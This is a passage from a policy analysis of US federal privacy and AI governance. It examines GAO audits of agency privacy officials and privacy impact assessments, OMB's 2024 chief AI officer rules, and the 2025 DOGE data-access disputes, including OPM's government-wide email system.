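Agencies were better at filling in forms and handling emergencies than at involving privacy officials in decisions about money, staff or whether a system could run. Before a federal computer system goes live, it needs an "authorization to operate", a formal approval based on its security and privacy risks. Half of the agencies had no complete policy on the privacy official's role in that approval. The Labor Department, which had refused to reorganize after the 2008 audit, acknowledged that its privacy official had no role in these decisions.

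Only the National Science Foundation met all ten practices. GAO made 62 recommendations to the other 23 agencies, one for each gap. The advocacy group EPIC wrote in *GAO Report* (2022) that most agencies had failed to fully carry out "statutory privacy requirements". That overstates the finding, because most of the gaps concerned guidance rather than statutes, and all 24 agencies had procedures for the privacy impact assessments that Congress requires.

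GAO also surveyed the officials who ran the privacy programs day to day, and all 24 agencies replied. It spoke to 11 outside experts: four privacy officials from smaller agencies, three researchers and four people from advocacy groups. They included Deirdre Mulligan, who had co-written the comparison of the radio chips, and a lawyer from EPIC. The experts' criticisms of PIAs therefore partly repeat older ones, from some of the same people.

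### Half of the privacy officials ran IT

Nine of the 24 agencies had made the chief information officer their SAOP, and three had chosen a deputy. Six more had chosen someone else with a different main job, such as the general counsel at Social Security or the assistant secretary for management at Treasury. At the other six, the SAOP had a title about privacy: Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Defense, Education and the Office of Personnel Management.

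This was some progress since 2008, when Commerce and Defense had given the privacy role to officials with other main jobs. But half of the agencies still gave it to officials who ran their computer systems, even though OMB had hinted in 2016 that they should not. Many agencies later gave the chief AI officer's post to someone who also held another job.

In 21 of the 24 agencies, the SAOP had delegated much of the daily oversight to someone more junior. OMB allows this, and the junior official may well have more expertise. GAO worried about how much attention privacy gets among agency leaders. An SAOP who is also the chief information officer has to raise budgets, purchases and security with the other leaders, which leaves less time for privacy. That officer may also have to judge systems that their own office built or bought.

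### What the privacy staff lacked

The survey listed nine possible difficulties, and privacy staff reported most of them:

| Difficulty | Agencies reporting it, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Enough resources | 21 |
| Applying privacy rules to new technologies | 20 |
| Hiring | 17 |
| Combining privacy and security safeguards | 16 |
| Coordinating with other offices | 15 |
| Getting program offices to follow the rules | 15 |
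| Keeping skilled staff | 15 |
| Training privacy staff | 14 |
| Using federal guidance | 9 |

Nearly any government office would say it needs more resources, so the count of 21 is weak evidence by itself, and the details are more useful. Homeland Security's Privacy Office had 35% of its positions vacant and blamed a severe shortage of qualified applicants. Justice could not find enough people with the right skills who would accept a government salary. Treasury said that agencies competed for the same small pool of specialists and that it sometimes lost staff to agencies that paid more for similar work. The Federal Privacy Council ran an eight-week course for newcomers but repeatedly turned away parts of Health and Human Services because it had too few places.

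Thirteen of the 20 agencies blamed their difficulties with new technologies on a lack of federal guidance on things like cloud services and AI, or on a lack of expertise in applying the rules to them. The Agency for International Development asked when combining harmless data with other data makes it personal, a question that matters for AI in particular. Yet 16 agencies also told GAO that their PIA forms were flexible enough for new technologies, including AI. Both answers can be true, since a form can be flexible enough to cover an AI system even if staff don't know how to fill it in.

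### Assessments that start too late

Privacy staff at 22 agencies rated PIAs generally beneficial for managing privacy risks, staff at 20 for getting privacy considered in system design, and staff at 18 for informing the public. Two of the experts called the PIA a "speed bump" that can keep an agency from thoughtlessly making a bad decision.

GAO then asked how the process worked in practice.

| Question to the privacy office | Always | Sometimes | Never |
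|---|---|---|---|
| Do PIAs start early enough to affect decisions about design and data? | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Do you learn of every system that may need one? | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Can you hold staff accountable for doing them on time? | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Do outside overseers hold the agency accountable for this? | 13 | 6 | 4 |

(One agency did not know the answer to the last question.)

Twenty agencies said PIAs were good for system design, but only six always started them in time to affect it. One said it frequently did the PIA after the system was mostly or wholly complete. Another normally started at least 90 days before the authorization to operate, when most of the design choices have presumably been made. According to the experts, a late PIA just describes the program as it is. When GAO asked them what would most improve PIAs, several said forcing the conversation to happen earlier.

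As the third row suggests, a privacy office usually can't punish anyone. At the Department of Transportation, program offices sometimes went ahead without knowing that they needed a privacy review, until a colleague who knew the rules sent them to the privacy officer. The experts knew of systems with significant effects on privacy that had run for years with no PIA or an inaccurate one. In the last row, four agencies said that no outside body ever held them accountable for doing PIAs on time, as one would expect after the courts turned EPIC away.

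The high ratings of PIAs are probably the least reliable of these answers, because they came from the people whose job is to produce PIAs, and the published results give no example of a system that an agency redesigned because of one. The same people's admission that their PIAs start late is probably the most reliable finding in the survey, because it embarrasses their own agencies and the experts said the same. The complaints about accountability fall between the two in reliability, because a privacy office that says it lacks power is also arguing for more of it.

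Eleven offices said they always hear about every system. That answer is the hardest to believe, because an office can't count systems it has never heard of, as Homeland Security's Privacy Office had found with the ADVISE pilots.

### What 13 law enforcement agencies didn't know

A year earlier, GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen used face recognition in criminal investigations, and all 14 used systems that belonged to someone outside the federal government, such as a state or a company. Thirteen of the 14 did not know which of these systems their employees were using.

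An agency could easily miss this, because its usual triggers for a PIA are a purchase, a new system or an authorization to operate. None of these occurs when a federal investigator runs a photo through a state's system. Privacy offices told GAO in 2022 that they had the same trouble with cloud services and with existing technology put to a new use.

GAO recommended that each of the 13 agencies first find a way to track the outside systems and then assess the risks, including risks to privacy and accuracy. Twelve agreed to both steps, and the Postal Service agreed to one and partly to the other. EPIC also sued the Postal Service's law enforcement arm for using face recognition and social media monitoring without PIAs. By December 2022, 18 months after the audit, the agencies had not carried out 21 of the 26 recommendations, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity High-Risk Series*.

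Customs and Border Protection, the Secret Service and the FBI all had rules for tracking the systems by August 2022, but GAO did not receive their risk assessments, or see them published, until September 2024, November 2024 and June 2025 respectively. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives still had neither tracking rules nor risk assessments in March 2026. In an interim policy in December 2023, the Justice Department had told them to track the systems, but it then put its final policy on hold, and the two agencies were waiting for the final version.

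The Fish and Wildlife Service stopped using face recognition. By August 2023 it had closed its accounts with the one company it used, and it told GAO that it had no plans to resume. This changed what the agency did, not only its paperwork, but the change was fairly small because only two people there had held licenses. GAO doesn't report why the agency stopped.

Six of the 13 agencies belonged to Homeland Security or Justice, the two departments where a statute requires a senior privacy official. So having that official did not prevent the problem, although it also has more chances to occur in a department with many investigators.

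### The case for a full-time privacy chief

GAO's main proposal was that Congress consider requiring a senior official with privacy as the primary duty at every agency that lacked one. The official would have enough authority to make sure staff follow the rules and enough rank to take concerns to the agency head. Many of the gaps were in policies that need the cooperation of another senior official, such as the budget or personnel chief. The reasoning was that such an official would have the time to ask for that cooperation and the rank to get it.

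OMB's privacy staff agreed, telling GAO that a post written into law, like the chief information officer's, would bring more money and staff and a place among the agency's senior leaders. Homeland Security's privacy officials said that reporting directly to the secretary made a critical difference to how colleagues saw privacy, and Justice's said that a senior official should work only on privacy. A member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had argued for the same thing in a newspaper article. These people know the work well, but almost all of them work in privacy and would gain from a law that raised its status.

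GAO also cited as evidence that Homeland Security and Justice had generally complete policies for coordinating privacy with other functions. But seven other agencies had complete coordination policies too, and four of those had a chief information officer as SAOP. One of the seven was the State Department, where privacy staff said that working from one central office limited what they could see of a department spread around the world.

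GAO did not compare agencies by type of official, but its ratings can be used to do so. The table groups agencies by their SAOP's title in 2022, and a gap is any practice that an agency did not fully meet. The last column counts the gaps listed as closed on GAO's tracking list in the fall of 2025.

| SAOP's main job | Agencies | Gaps per agency | Of which coordination | Of which managing risk | Gaps closed |
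|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 6 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 9 of 16 |
| Chief information officer or deputy | 12 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 18 of 26 |
| Something else | 6 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 9 of 20 |

The agencies with privacy specialists in charge did best on coordination, as GAO would predict. But those with chief information officers in charge did better overall and later closed more of their gaps. The order stays the same after removing the worst agency from each group. With so few agencies, the differences could easily be chance, and chief information officers had an advantage on risk management because the security staff they supervise produce much of the paperwork. Still, GAO's own measure doesn't show that a full-time privacy chief produces a more complete program.

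Individual agencies fit the same pattern. The National Science Foundation met every practice. Its chief information officer served as SAOP, and its privacy lead worked directly with the owners of each system, though it is a small agency with fairly simple lines of communication. The Office of Personnel Management had a chief privacy officer with a separate office, but it had six gaps, tied with Agriculture for the most.

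The personnel office's gaps partly reflect how GAO measured. GAO noted that some of the agency's policies dated from before the privacy office separated from the chief information officer's, so a reform that GAO favored had put the policies out of date. In January 2020 the head of the privacy office had sent the agency's director a memo about the staff the office needed. GAO accepted the memo as evidence of involvement but still counted a gap, because no policy required the official to be involved regularly. GAO's objection is reasonable, since the next official might not write a memo. But a policy saying that the official takes part in staffing would have met the standard even if the official never requested staff.

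Homeland Security and Justice also had gaps. Neither had a complete strategy for monitoring its privacy safeguards or a strategy that stated how much privacy risk it would accept. Homeland Security had only partly defined its privacy official's role in approving systems, and 35% of its privacy office was vacant even though the law gave it a chief privacy officer. If Congress created another 20 or so privacy chiefs, they would at first compete for the same small pool of experienced staff.

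Justice rejected both of GAO's recommendations to it. It replied that its cybersecurity order already described how it handled privacy risks, and that its staff checked every safeguard when first approving a system and rechecked some regularly afterwards. GAO answered that Justice's documents set no acceptable level of risk and did not say how often staff would check each safeguard. They disagreed about what the documents contained, and neither offered evidence about whether Justice's systems protected people's privacy.

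The survey could have provided a better test. GAO knew which agencies always started their PIAs early and which had a full-time privacy chief. If agencies with a full-time chief had been more likely to always start early, that would have been evidence for the proposal, because an early start gives the officer a chance to change the design. But GAO published only the survey totals, and it left out the written answers partly so that readers could not identify agencies.

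GAO also didn't compare results for the public. It described three data breaches from late 2019 and 2020 that each affected at least 300,000 people, two of them at Homeland Security and Justice. These breaches are weak evidence about privacy chiefs, because those departments hold huge amounts of sensitive data and a privacy chief doesn't run their network security. A fair comparison would have to account for how much data each agency holds and how attractive it is to thieves.

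### How the recommendations fared

By the fall of 2025, agencies had carried out 36 of the 62 recommendations (58%), though the latest updates on GAO's list were from May 2025, so the number may have risen since. After about three years, agencies were somewhat behind the usual pace. Agencies across the government had carried out 75% of GAO's recommendations after four years, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024), a letter to the Social Security Administration.

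Most of the closed recommendations led to a new document. Veterans Affairs closed one by setting up a privacy steering committee whose charter mentions workforce planning. Social Security closed another, about its privacy official's role in approving systems, by recording that the official had delegated those reviews to other staff. This met the recommendation because GAO had asked the agency to document the role of the senior agency official for privacy "or other designated privacy ...", but it did not address GAO's main concern, that senior officials leave privacy to their juniors.

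GAO did read the documents closely. For example, Treasury issued a directive telling its bureau heads to make sure that someone reviewed the privacy aspects of IT budgets, but GAO kept the recommendation open because the directive did not specify which privacy staff would do it.

Justice had refused to write a monitoring strategy and a privacy risk strategy, but it added the first to its handbook in March 2025 and issued the second in April. Housing and Urban Development also rejected a recommendation to write a risk strategy and later wrote one. The agencies may have come to agree with GAO, or they may have found it easier to write the documents than to keep explaining why they hadn't.

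The most promising change was at Homeland Security. By December 2023 its guidance required the chief privacy officer's approval before any system could get an authorization to operate. Schlanger listed this kind of required sign-off among an advisory office's tools. GAO saw evidence that privacy staff took part in the reviews, but it doesn't report whether they ever turned a system down.

OMB had agreed to GAO's two recommendations for it, which were to help agencies share advice on new technologies and on PIAs. These were probably among the easiest in the report to carry out, as the Federal Privacy Council already existed and could have circulated good examples. By March 2024, when OMB issued its first AI rules, it had not shown GAO that it had acted on either, and both were still open in the fall of 2025.

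Congress had apparently not acted on the main proposal by late 2026 either. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2023) to update the law on federal information security would have required the head of each agency to designate a chief privacy officer, and the House had a companion bill. The Senate bill got no further than a report by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) of 2023* (2024), dated December 9, less than a month before that Congress ended. In February 2026, the Office of Rep. Trahan's report on reforming the Privacy Act, *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), included a section called "Resource Chief Privacy Officers".

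An amendment drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) called for a privacy officer in a central leadership position, with a view of the agency's operations and enough rank to deal regularly with its head. OMB's 2016 memorandum had described the SAOP in almost the same words, yet while it was in force, 12 of the 24 agencies had a chief information officer or a deputy in the job. Unless such a law also made privacy the officer's main duty, as GAO had proposed, an agency could comply by giving the same person another title.

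## 2019 to 2024: the chief AI officer is created

With AI, as with privacy, the government asked agencies for documents before it gave anyone much authority over what the documents described. President Trump signed executive orders on AI in 2019 and 2020, and Congress passed an AI law in 2020. None of these gave an official at each agency the rank or power to change how colleagues used AI.

### Orders that left nobody clearly in charge

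Executive Order 13859, from February 2019, was mostly about speeding up AI research and avoiding needless regulation. It also required agencies that regulate AI in the private sector to publish plans based on guidance from OMB. OMB issued the guidance in November 2020, more than a year late, and did not specify which agencies had to write a plan.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, looked for the plans in late 2022, about 18 months after they were due. They asked a member of the White House committee responsible which agencies the order covered and got no answer, so they drew up their own list of 41 (40 in a later study). Five agencies had published a plan. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes allowing it to regulate AI and four regulatory actions it intended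 to take, probably because it had already been working on an AI strategy.

Trump's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) covered agencies' own use of AI. Each agency had to follow nine principles, compile a yearly inventory of its AI uses, and name one or more "responsible official(s)" to coordinate the work. The order set no minimum rank for these officials and did not require them to know anything about AI. Their only real power was to approve the agency's plans to fix or retire each AI application that broke the principles. The agency had to write these plans within 120 days of finishing its inventory, but then only had to "strive" to carry them out, as far as its existing resources allowed.

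Later that month Congress passed the AI in Government Act, which gave OMB until October 2021 to tell agencies how to buy and use AI. OMB issued that guidance in March 2024.

Without that guidance, agencies were often unsure what to report. Lawrence and colleagues searched for the inventories of 220 agencies and found none for 168 of them. Some of those agencies presumably had no AI, and nobody had told them whether to report that. The Department of Housing and Urban Development published an inventory that listed no AI, although earlier researchers had found some there.

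In December 2023, GAO checked the quality of the inventories at 23 of the 24 CFO Act agencies, all except Defense. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 AI uses, of which about 200 were in operation. Five of the 20 gave complete information about every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. Two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. Ten of the 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them.

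GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Several large departments, including Commerce, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, still needed to write the plan for fixing or retiring AI that broke the principles, although agencies had in theory been required to deal with faulty AI for three years. By July 2025, GAO had counted four of the 35 as carried out.

### What Canada tried, and what Selbst expected

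Meanwhile, Canada's Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal departments, had issued a directive in 2019 requiring an AI assessment for automated systems that make or help make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a visa. The directive applied to systems that departments built or bought from April 2020.

Before launching such a system, staff fill in a questionnaire about its purpose, design, data and likely effects. The answers produce a score, which puts the system in one of four impact levels, and the safeguards get stricter with each level. A human must make the final decision at the two upper levels but not at the two lower ones. A system in the top level also needs the Treasury Board's approval. Departments must publish the questionnaire results.

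The weak point is that the people who want the system also answer the questions. They can lower the score by 15% by reporting enough precautions, which gives them a reason both to take precautions and to exaggerate them.

Evidence on how departments have used the assessment is thin. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a register of about 300 automated tools that the Canadian government had used or tried. The official list then held fewer than two dozen assessments. The directive doesn't cover older systems or tools that play no part in decisions about individuals, so a tool without an assessment doesn't necessarily break the rules. Still, the gap suggests that a compulsory assessment can miss most of a government's automation. The counts don't show whether any department changed a system because of its score.

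American scholars were debating similar assessments for private companies. The law professor Andrew Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, distinguished two goals. One was to make developers think about harms early and reduce them, and the other was to record their decisions and reasons to help later lawmakers.

Selbst was doubtful about the first goal, at least in the short run. His argument runs roughly as follows:

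1. Only the people building a system know enough about it to assess it properly.
2. A regulator therefore has to leave them a lot of discretion and rely on their cooperation.
3. Companies want to make money and avoid liability, so they will tend to interpret the requirement in ways that suit those aims.
4. The assessment will then often change less than its designers hoped.

He thought the second goal was more realistic because even imperfect compliance leaves useful records. He also suggested that regulators learn how developers work and ask for documents at "pause points", the moments in a project when a company can easily hand over information.

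The argument applies somewhat differently to a federal agency because the agency is often the customer. It can refuse to buy a system if the vendor won't explain it, which a regulator usually can't do. But if the agency badly wants the system or already depends on it, its own staff have the same reasons as the vendor to make the assessment look good.

### The new officer

In May 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president, recommended clearer leadership on AI within agencies. It wanted one official to promote AI and manage its risks, because it thought that person could balance the two. Five months later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which directed agencies to name a chief AI officer.

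OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), memorandum M-24-10, set out the details. OMB published a draft in November 2023, took public comments, and issued the final version on March 28, 2024. Agencies had 60 days to name their officers.

OMB gave the officer 21 duties. Ten were about coordination, such as telling the chief financial officer what the work would cost. Four were about promoting AI, including speaking publicly about its benefits. The other seven were about risk, including carrying out risk assessments where necessary and setting up controls to keep the agency from using AI that failed the requirements. These controls included helping the officials who decide whether a computer system may operate. In 2022 many agencies had still not fully defined the privacy official's role in that decision.

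A CFO Act agency had to choose a chief AI officer at the level of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career managers, or its equivalent. Smaller agencies could choose someone at GS-15, the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale. The officer had to be senior enough to deal regularly with the agency's leaders, including the deputy secretary.

As under the current rules, the officer could also hold another post. At CFO Act agencies, however, AI specifically, rather than data or IT in general, had to be "a primary role" of the officer, though the officer could have other primary roles too.

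Each CFO Act agency had to set up an AI governance board, with the deputy secretary as chair and the chief AI officer as vice-chair. Neither could delegate the role, and the full board had to meet at least twice a year. The other members had to include officials responsible for privacy, civil rights, security, law, budget and procurement. The board gave the AI officer a regular meeting with the people who control the money and the contracts, which many privacy officials lacked. But two meetings a year are hardly enough to examine individual systems at a department with dozens or hundreds of them.

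### Which AI needed safeguards

OMB applied the strictest rules to two categories of AI. "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect such things as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. "Rights-impacting" AI served as a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organization that had a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity or access to essential services. A system could be in both categories.

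OMB listed 14 groups of uses that it presumed to be safety-impacting and 14 that it presumed to be rights-impacting, to save agencies from arguing about obvious cases. The first list included controlling dams and driving vehicles. The second included identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk that a traveler poses, screening job applicants and detecting benefit fraud. An agency's chief AI officer could decide that a listed use did not meet the definition, but only with a written risk assessment of that system.

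For AI in either category, the agency had to complete an AI impact assessment, which, like the current one, covered the system's purpose and data. The agency also had to identify the people most affected and the ways the AI or the wider system might fail. Where possible, it had to state the expected benefit in numbers it could check after launch.

If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh the risks", the agency was not supposed to use the AI. OMB required a realistic test and an independent review before launch. After launch, the agency had to monitor the AI and repeat the test at least once a year. These ongoing duties were stricter than anything in NEPA or the PIA rules.

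For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to look for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups, consult the communities affected, tell people when the AI had contributed to a decision against them, and offer them a human review where practicable.

In the invented fraud example, the benefits agency would therefore have had to notify all 2,000 people whose payments it held, including the 600 honest ones, and explain any right to appeal. It would also have had to check whether the people wrongly flagged came mainly from one group. But OMB exempted fraud detection from the rule that agencies must let people opt out of AI, so the agency would not have had to offer claimants that choice.

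Selbst's point about information applied here too. If an agency made a "reasonable effort" to get a vendor's data and failed, it could rely on the vendor's description, which meant depending on the vendor's honesty. If the agency couldn't see inside the model, it could run cases through it and examine the answers. Testing is a decent answer to Selbst's worry, since an agency can find out that a model wrongly flags 30% of cases even if it doesn't know why.

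### The duty to stop

OMB set a deadline of December 1, 2024. After that date, an agency had to stop using any safety-impacting or rights-impacting AI that did not meet the requirements. (Intelligence agencies were exempt.) There were two ways to keep a noncompliant system running:

- **An extension.** The agency could ask OMB for up to one more year for a particular use. It had to apply by October 15, explain why it could not comply in time, and describe how it would limit the risks meanwhile. OMB would not renew an extension.
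- **A waiver.** The chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

Only the chief AI officer could grant a waiver or exempt a listed use from the safeguards. The officer had to report each decision to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a yearly summary of these decisions, as far as the law allowed. Agencies could not weaken this accountability by delegating the decisions, as most had done with the daily oversight of privacy.

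The table compares the rules on AI with OMB's 2016 rules on senior privacy officials and the older rules on PIAs.

| | Privacy | AI, from March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum rank at large agencies | Deputy assistant secretary or equivalent | Senior Executive Service or equivalent |
| Expertise | Privacy | AI |
| May hold another main job | Yes | Yes |
| Regular contact | With the agency head | With senior leaders, including the deputy secretary |
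| Coordination | A council of officials from different agencies | A similar council, plus a board inside each large agency |
| Delegation | Most daily work | Anything except waivers and exemptions |
| Public consultation | Not required for a PIA | Required for rights-impacting AI |
| If an agency skips the assessment | No automatic consequence | It must stop using the system |

OMB mostly reused the privacy model for the official's rank, expertise and contacts, and still let the official hold a second job. The provisions in the last four rows of the table were largely new. The biggest change was the duty to stop using noncompliant AI, although the 2020 order had included a weaker version. A program manager could ignore a missing privacy impact assessment at little risk, but a missing AI assessment could now force the agency to stop using the system. Because the chief AI officer could prevent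 this by signing a waiver, the officer gained bargaining power with program managers.

No one outside the executive branch could directly enforce the duty, however, because OMB wrote that the memorandum created no rights for the public. OMB could see waivers and exemptions, but it would have trouble spotting a system that an agency had wrongly left out of both categories of AI that required safeguards. OMB tied the deadline to the use of AI, not its design or purchase, though it noted that the safeguards work best early in development. An agency could therefore comply by assessing a finished system just before launch, as many agencies did with PIAs.

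An agency could also escape the requirements by reducing the AI's role until its output was no longer a principal basis for the decision. Similarly, agencies add protections to construction projects to avoid writing full environmental impact statements. Reducing the AI's role would benefit the public if caseworkers then examined each claim independently, but if they just clicked "confirm", the decisions would still rest on the AI's output.

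### The first six months

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, commissioned a study of how agencies had responded. The resulting paper, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), draws on a search of websites, budget documents and agency plans up to October 20, 2024, and on anonymous interviews with a small group of chief AI officers.

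Most were at Stanford, and one of them, Daniel Ho, also co-wrote the 2023 study of the earlier orders. Ho was on the advisory committee that had recommended clearer AI leadership, so he had some reason to hope the new role would succeed. That makes the study's criticisms a bit more credible.

Of 266 agencies, 80 had publicly named a chief AI officer, including all 24 CFO Act agencies. This count probably understates compliance, because an agency could report its officer to OMB without naming the officer on its website. The researchers also counted parts of departments as separate agencies, and it was not entirely clear whether each part needed its own officer.

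Of the 80 officers, 71 (89%) also held another post. Chief information officers made up 29% of the 80 and chief data officers 15%. Most large agencies had also given the privacy role to an official with another job. Only the Justice Department chose a chief AI officer from outside government. It appointed Jonathan Mayer, a professor of computer science and public affairs, in February 2024, before OMB issued the memorandum.

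The researchers could confirm that 45 of the 80 officers had worked in technology outside government, but fewer had worked on AI. Three had doctorates in computer science. A chief AI officer who has never tested a model may find it hard to judge whether a vendor's test was any good, though the job doesn't require the ability to build one.

Most agencies asked for little money. In their budget requests for fiscal 2025, 65% of the 266 agencies did not specifically request funds for AI. Apart from Defense, those that requested money to support their AI officers asked for $270,000 on average, enough for perhaps one or two senior employees. Twenty agencies requested staff for the officer, and all but Defense asked for one to nine people. Defense requested $435 million, but that is hardly comparable, because its digital and AI office dates from 2022 and runs large programs of its own.

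The budget figures may understate agencies' commitment. Agencies prepared these requests after seeing OMB's draft memorandum but before OMB issued the final version, and general IT budgets cover some AI work. But the Commerce Department called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement in its own plan.

Agencies did much better at producing documents. All 24 CFO Act agencies published plans for complying with the memorandum, five of them a few weeks late. In total, 42 agencies published plans and 13 more declared that they did not use AI. Wang and colleagues compare the 86% of large agencies that responded with the 12% that had published plans under the 2019 order. The improvement is real, but OMB had made it much clearer in 2024 who had to respond.

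Most of the plans lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies, 37 mentioned an AI governance body, but only 14 explained how it would achieve its goals. Twenty-five had internal guidance on generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images), 14 reported having safeguards for it, and only nine explained how the safeguards worked.

These numbers are based on the agencies' plans, which may have left out some safeguards. The researchers had to reconstruct OMB's template for the plans from phrases that several agencies had copied, and OMB did not require agencies to answer every item. Still, some plans described changes in conduct. Social Security had blocked most employees from using outside generative AI services, to prevent leaks of personal data. The State Department required a human to review everything that generative AI produced. The study does not establish whether the chief AI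 officers were responsible for either rule.

### What the officers told the researchers

The officers mostly defended holding two jobs as practical. They said they had little time and no new money, and that an insider already knew the agency's systems and people. One expected colleagues to resist another standalone executive post. Officers at small agencies doubted there was enough work for a full-time job, which is plausible because some small agencies use hardly any AI.

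Officers at larger agencies saw more reason for a dedicated post. One described the strain of answering Congress, auditors and journalists on top of the AI work. GAO had made the same argument for full-time privacy chiefs two years earlier.

One officer also thought the council where the chief AI officers meet had too little real knowledge of AI. Several said that people in government did not understand how AI differs from ordinary software. This matters for the assessments because ordinary software usually works as specified, while an AI model can pass every functional test and still be wrong about a fifth of the cases it handles.

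Wang and colleagues concluded from the interviews that short deadlines and a narrow focus on risk rules could encourage "compliance theater". The phrase is similar to Edelman and Waldman's work on symbolic compliance in companies, but Wang and colleagues worried that paperwork would distract officers from leading on AI innovation. Officers who find the safeguards burdensome have an interest in calling them theater, and the interviews can't show whether the paperwork protected anyone.

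The study also ended six weeks before the most important part of the memorandum, the duty to stop using noncompliant AI, took effect on December 1, 2024. As the paper acknowledges, it measured formal compliance. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced the memorandum with new rules and a new deadline.

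## 2025 to 2026: privacy officials and the push to pool government data

Most of the privacy officials described so far faced a program manager who wanted more data, and they could hope that the agency's leaders would side with them. In January 2025 the leaders themselves wanted the data. On the day he returned to office, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House group closely tied to the businessman Elon Musk. He ordered agency heads to set up "DOGE Teams" and to give the group full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

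On March 20, Trump (2025) went further in *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, ordering agencies to share and combine their records with each other to catch overpayments and fraud. According to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), this also applied to data from state programs that receive federal money.

### The government's case

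The Privacy Act bans disclosing records without consent, but it makes an exception for an agency's own employees who need the records for their duties. The administration therefore argued that members of a DOGE Team were employees of the agency, whether on its payroll or on loan, and that they needed the records to find fraud and waste and to modernize old computer systems. If both claims are true, nobody has disclosed anything to an outsider, and a privacy officer has little legal basis for objecting. The PIA rules don't help much either, because it is debatable whether letting new people log in to an old database requires a new or updated PIA.

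*DOGE and the Three Bears* describes a dispute over the first step, lending DOGE staff to the Labor Department, the health department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The loans relied on a law that lets one agency buy services from another, so DOGE had to be an "agency". But the government avoided that label elsewhere, because agencies have to answer public records requests. The judge called DOGE a "Goldilocks entity" but thought, at that early stage, that it probably counted as an agency for the loans. Lewis and Jacobson, who is a former general counsel of OMB, argue that DOGE had no legal power to do most of what it did.

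There is a decent argument for the second step, since separate databases make fraud easier and GAO has long wanted agencies to match more of their payments against death records. But that matching requires a list of dead people and a list of payees, not everyone's medical history. A judge repeatedly asked why DOGE needed unredacted records at Social Security and found the answers "imprecise, contradictory, and insufficient".

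The search doesn't seem to have found much there. In *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security*, an investigation for the news organization ProPublica, Hager (2025) called it fruitless. Hager drew on dozens of insiders and 15 hours of interviews with Leland Dudek, then the acting commissioner. Dudek had reason to blame DOGE for a bad year, but he also admitted making some things worse himself.

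### An assessment nine days after the lawsuit

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, got new leaders on January 20, 2025. Four days later it could email the entire federal workforce from a single address. On January 27 two anonymous federal employees sued, arguing that OPM had to complete a privacy impact assessment (PIA) for the new system. The next day OPM used the system to offer federal employees a deferred resignation.

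OPM published a PIA on February 5. That day, it asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Government Executive's *OPM asks to dismiss email server lawsuit, citing misinterpretation of law* (2025). The agency argued that it had never needed a PIA and that the case was now moot because it had written one, as MeriTalk's *OPM says its email system does not pose privacy risk* reported.

OPM was probably right about the law, because Bolten's 2003 memorandum exempts systems that hold data only about government employees. In *Renewed Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order*, the plaintiffs' lawyer, McClanahan (2025), asked the court to stop the system until OPM had published a "legally sufficient" PIA. Judge Randolph Moss refused on February 17, writing that the plaintiffs were not trying to protect tax or medical records but "their work email addresses", according to Reason's *In DOGE Lawsuit,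 Judge Declines To Block White House Emailing Federal Employees*.

OPM's *Privacy Impact Assessment for Government-Wide Email System (GWES)* (2025), revised on February 28, lists a senior adviser to the director as the contact and the chief information officer, Greg Hogan, as the reviewing official. It lists no privacy official, although OPM had a chief privacy officer with a separate office in 2022. CNN reported in mid-February 2025 that OPM had dismissed members of its privacy team, though an OPM official denied that the whole team had gone.

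OPM's privacy impact assessment covers seven risks, such as wrong email addresses, and gives a reassuring answer to each. It leaves out the most obvious risk, that employees might reply with sensitive information. Six days before the assessment, OPM had started asking every federal employee to email five bullet points about their past week's work, and it acknowledged in the assessment that it might use the replies in personnel decisions.

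OPM said in the PIA that its approved security plans covered the system, a claim readers had to take on trust. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025) later concluded that the plans did not cover it. Managers had launched the system without the usual reviews and registered it more than three months late. By early August they still had not properly chosen or tested safeguards for it. Replies may have ended up in several places, including the laptop of the specialist who ran the system, and OPM could not tell whether any contained classified information.

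OPM replied that its review boards "may only make non-binding recommendations" and that the chief information officer makes the final decision. Hogan had approved the system in consultation with the acting director and then reviewed its PIA. Bolten's rule that the buyer of a system may not review its PIA was meant to prevent roughly this, but Hogan may not have technically broken it because OPM built the system itself.

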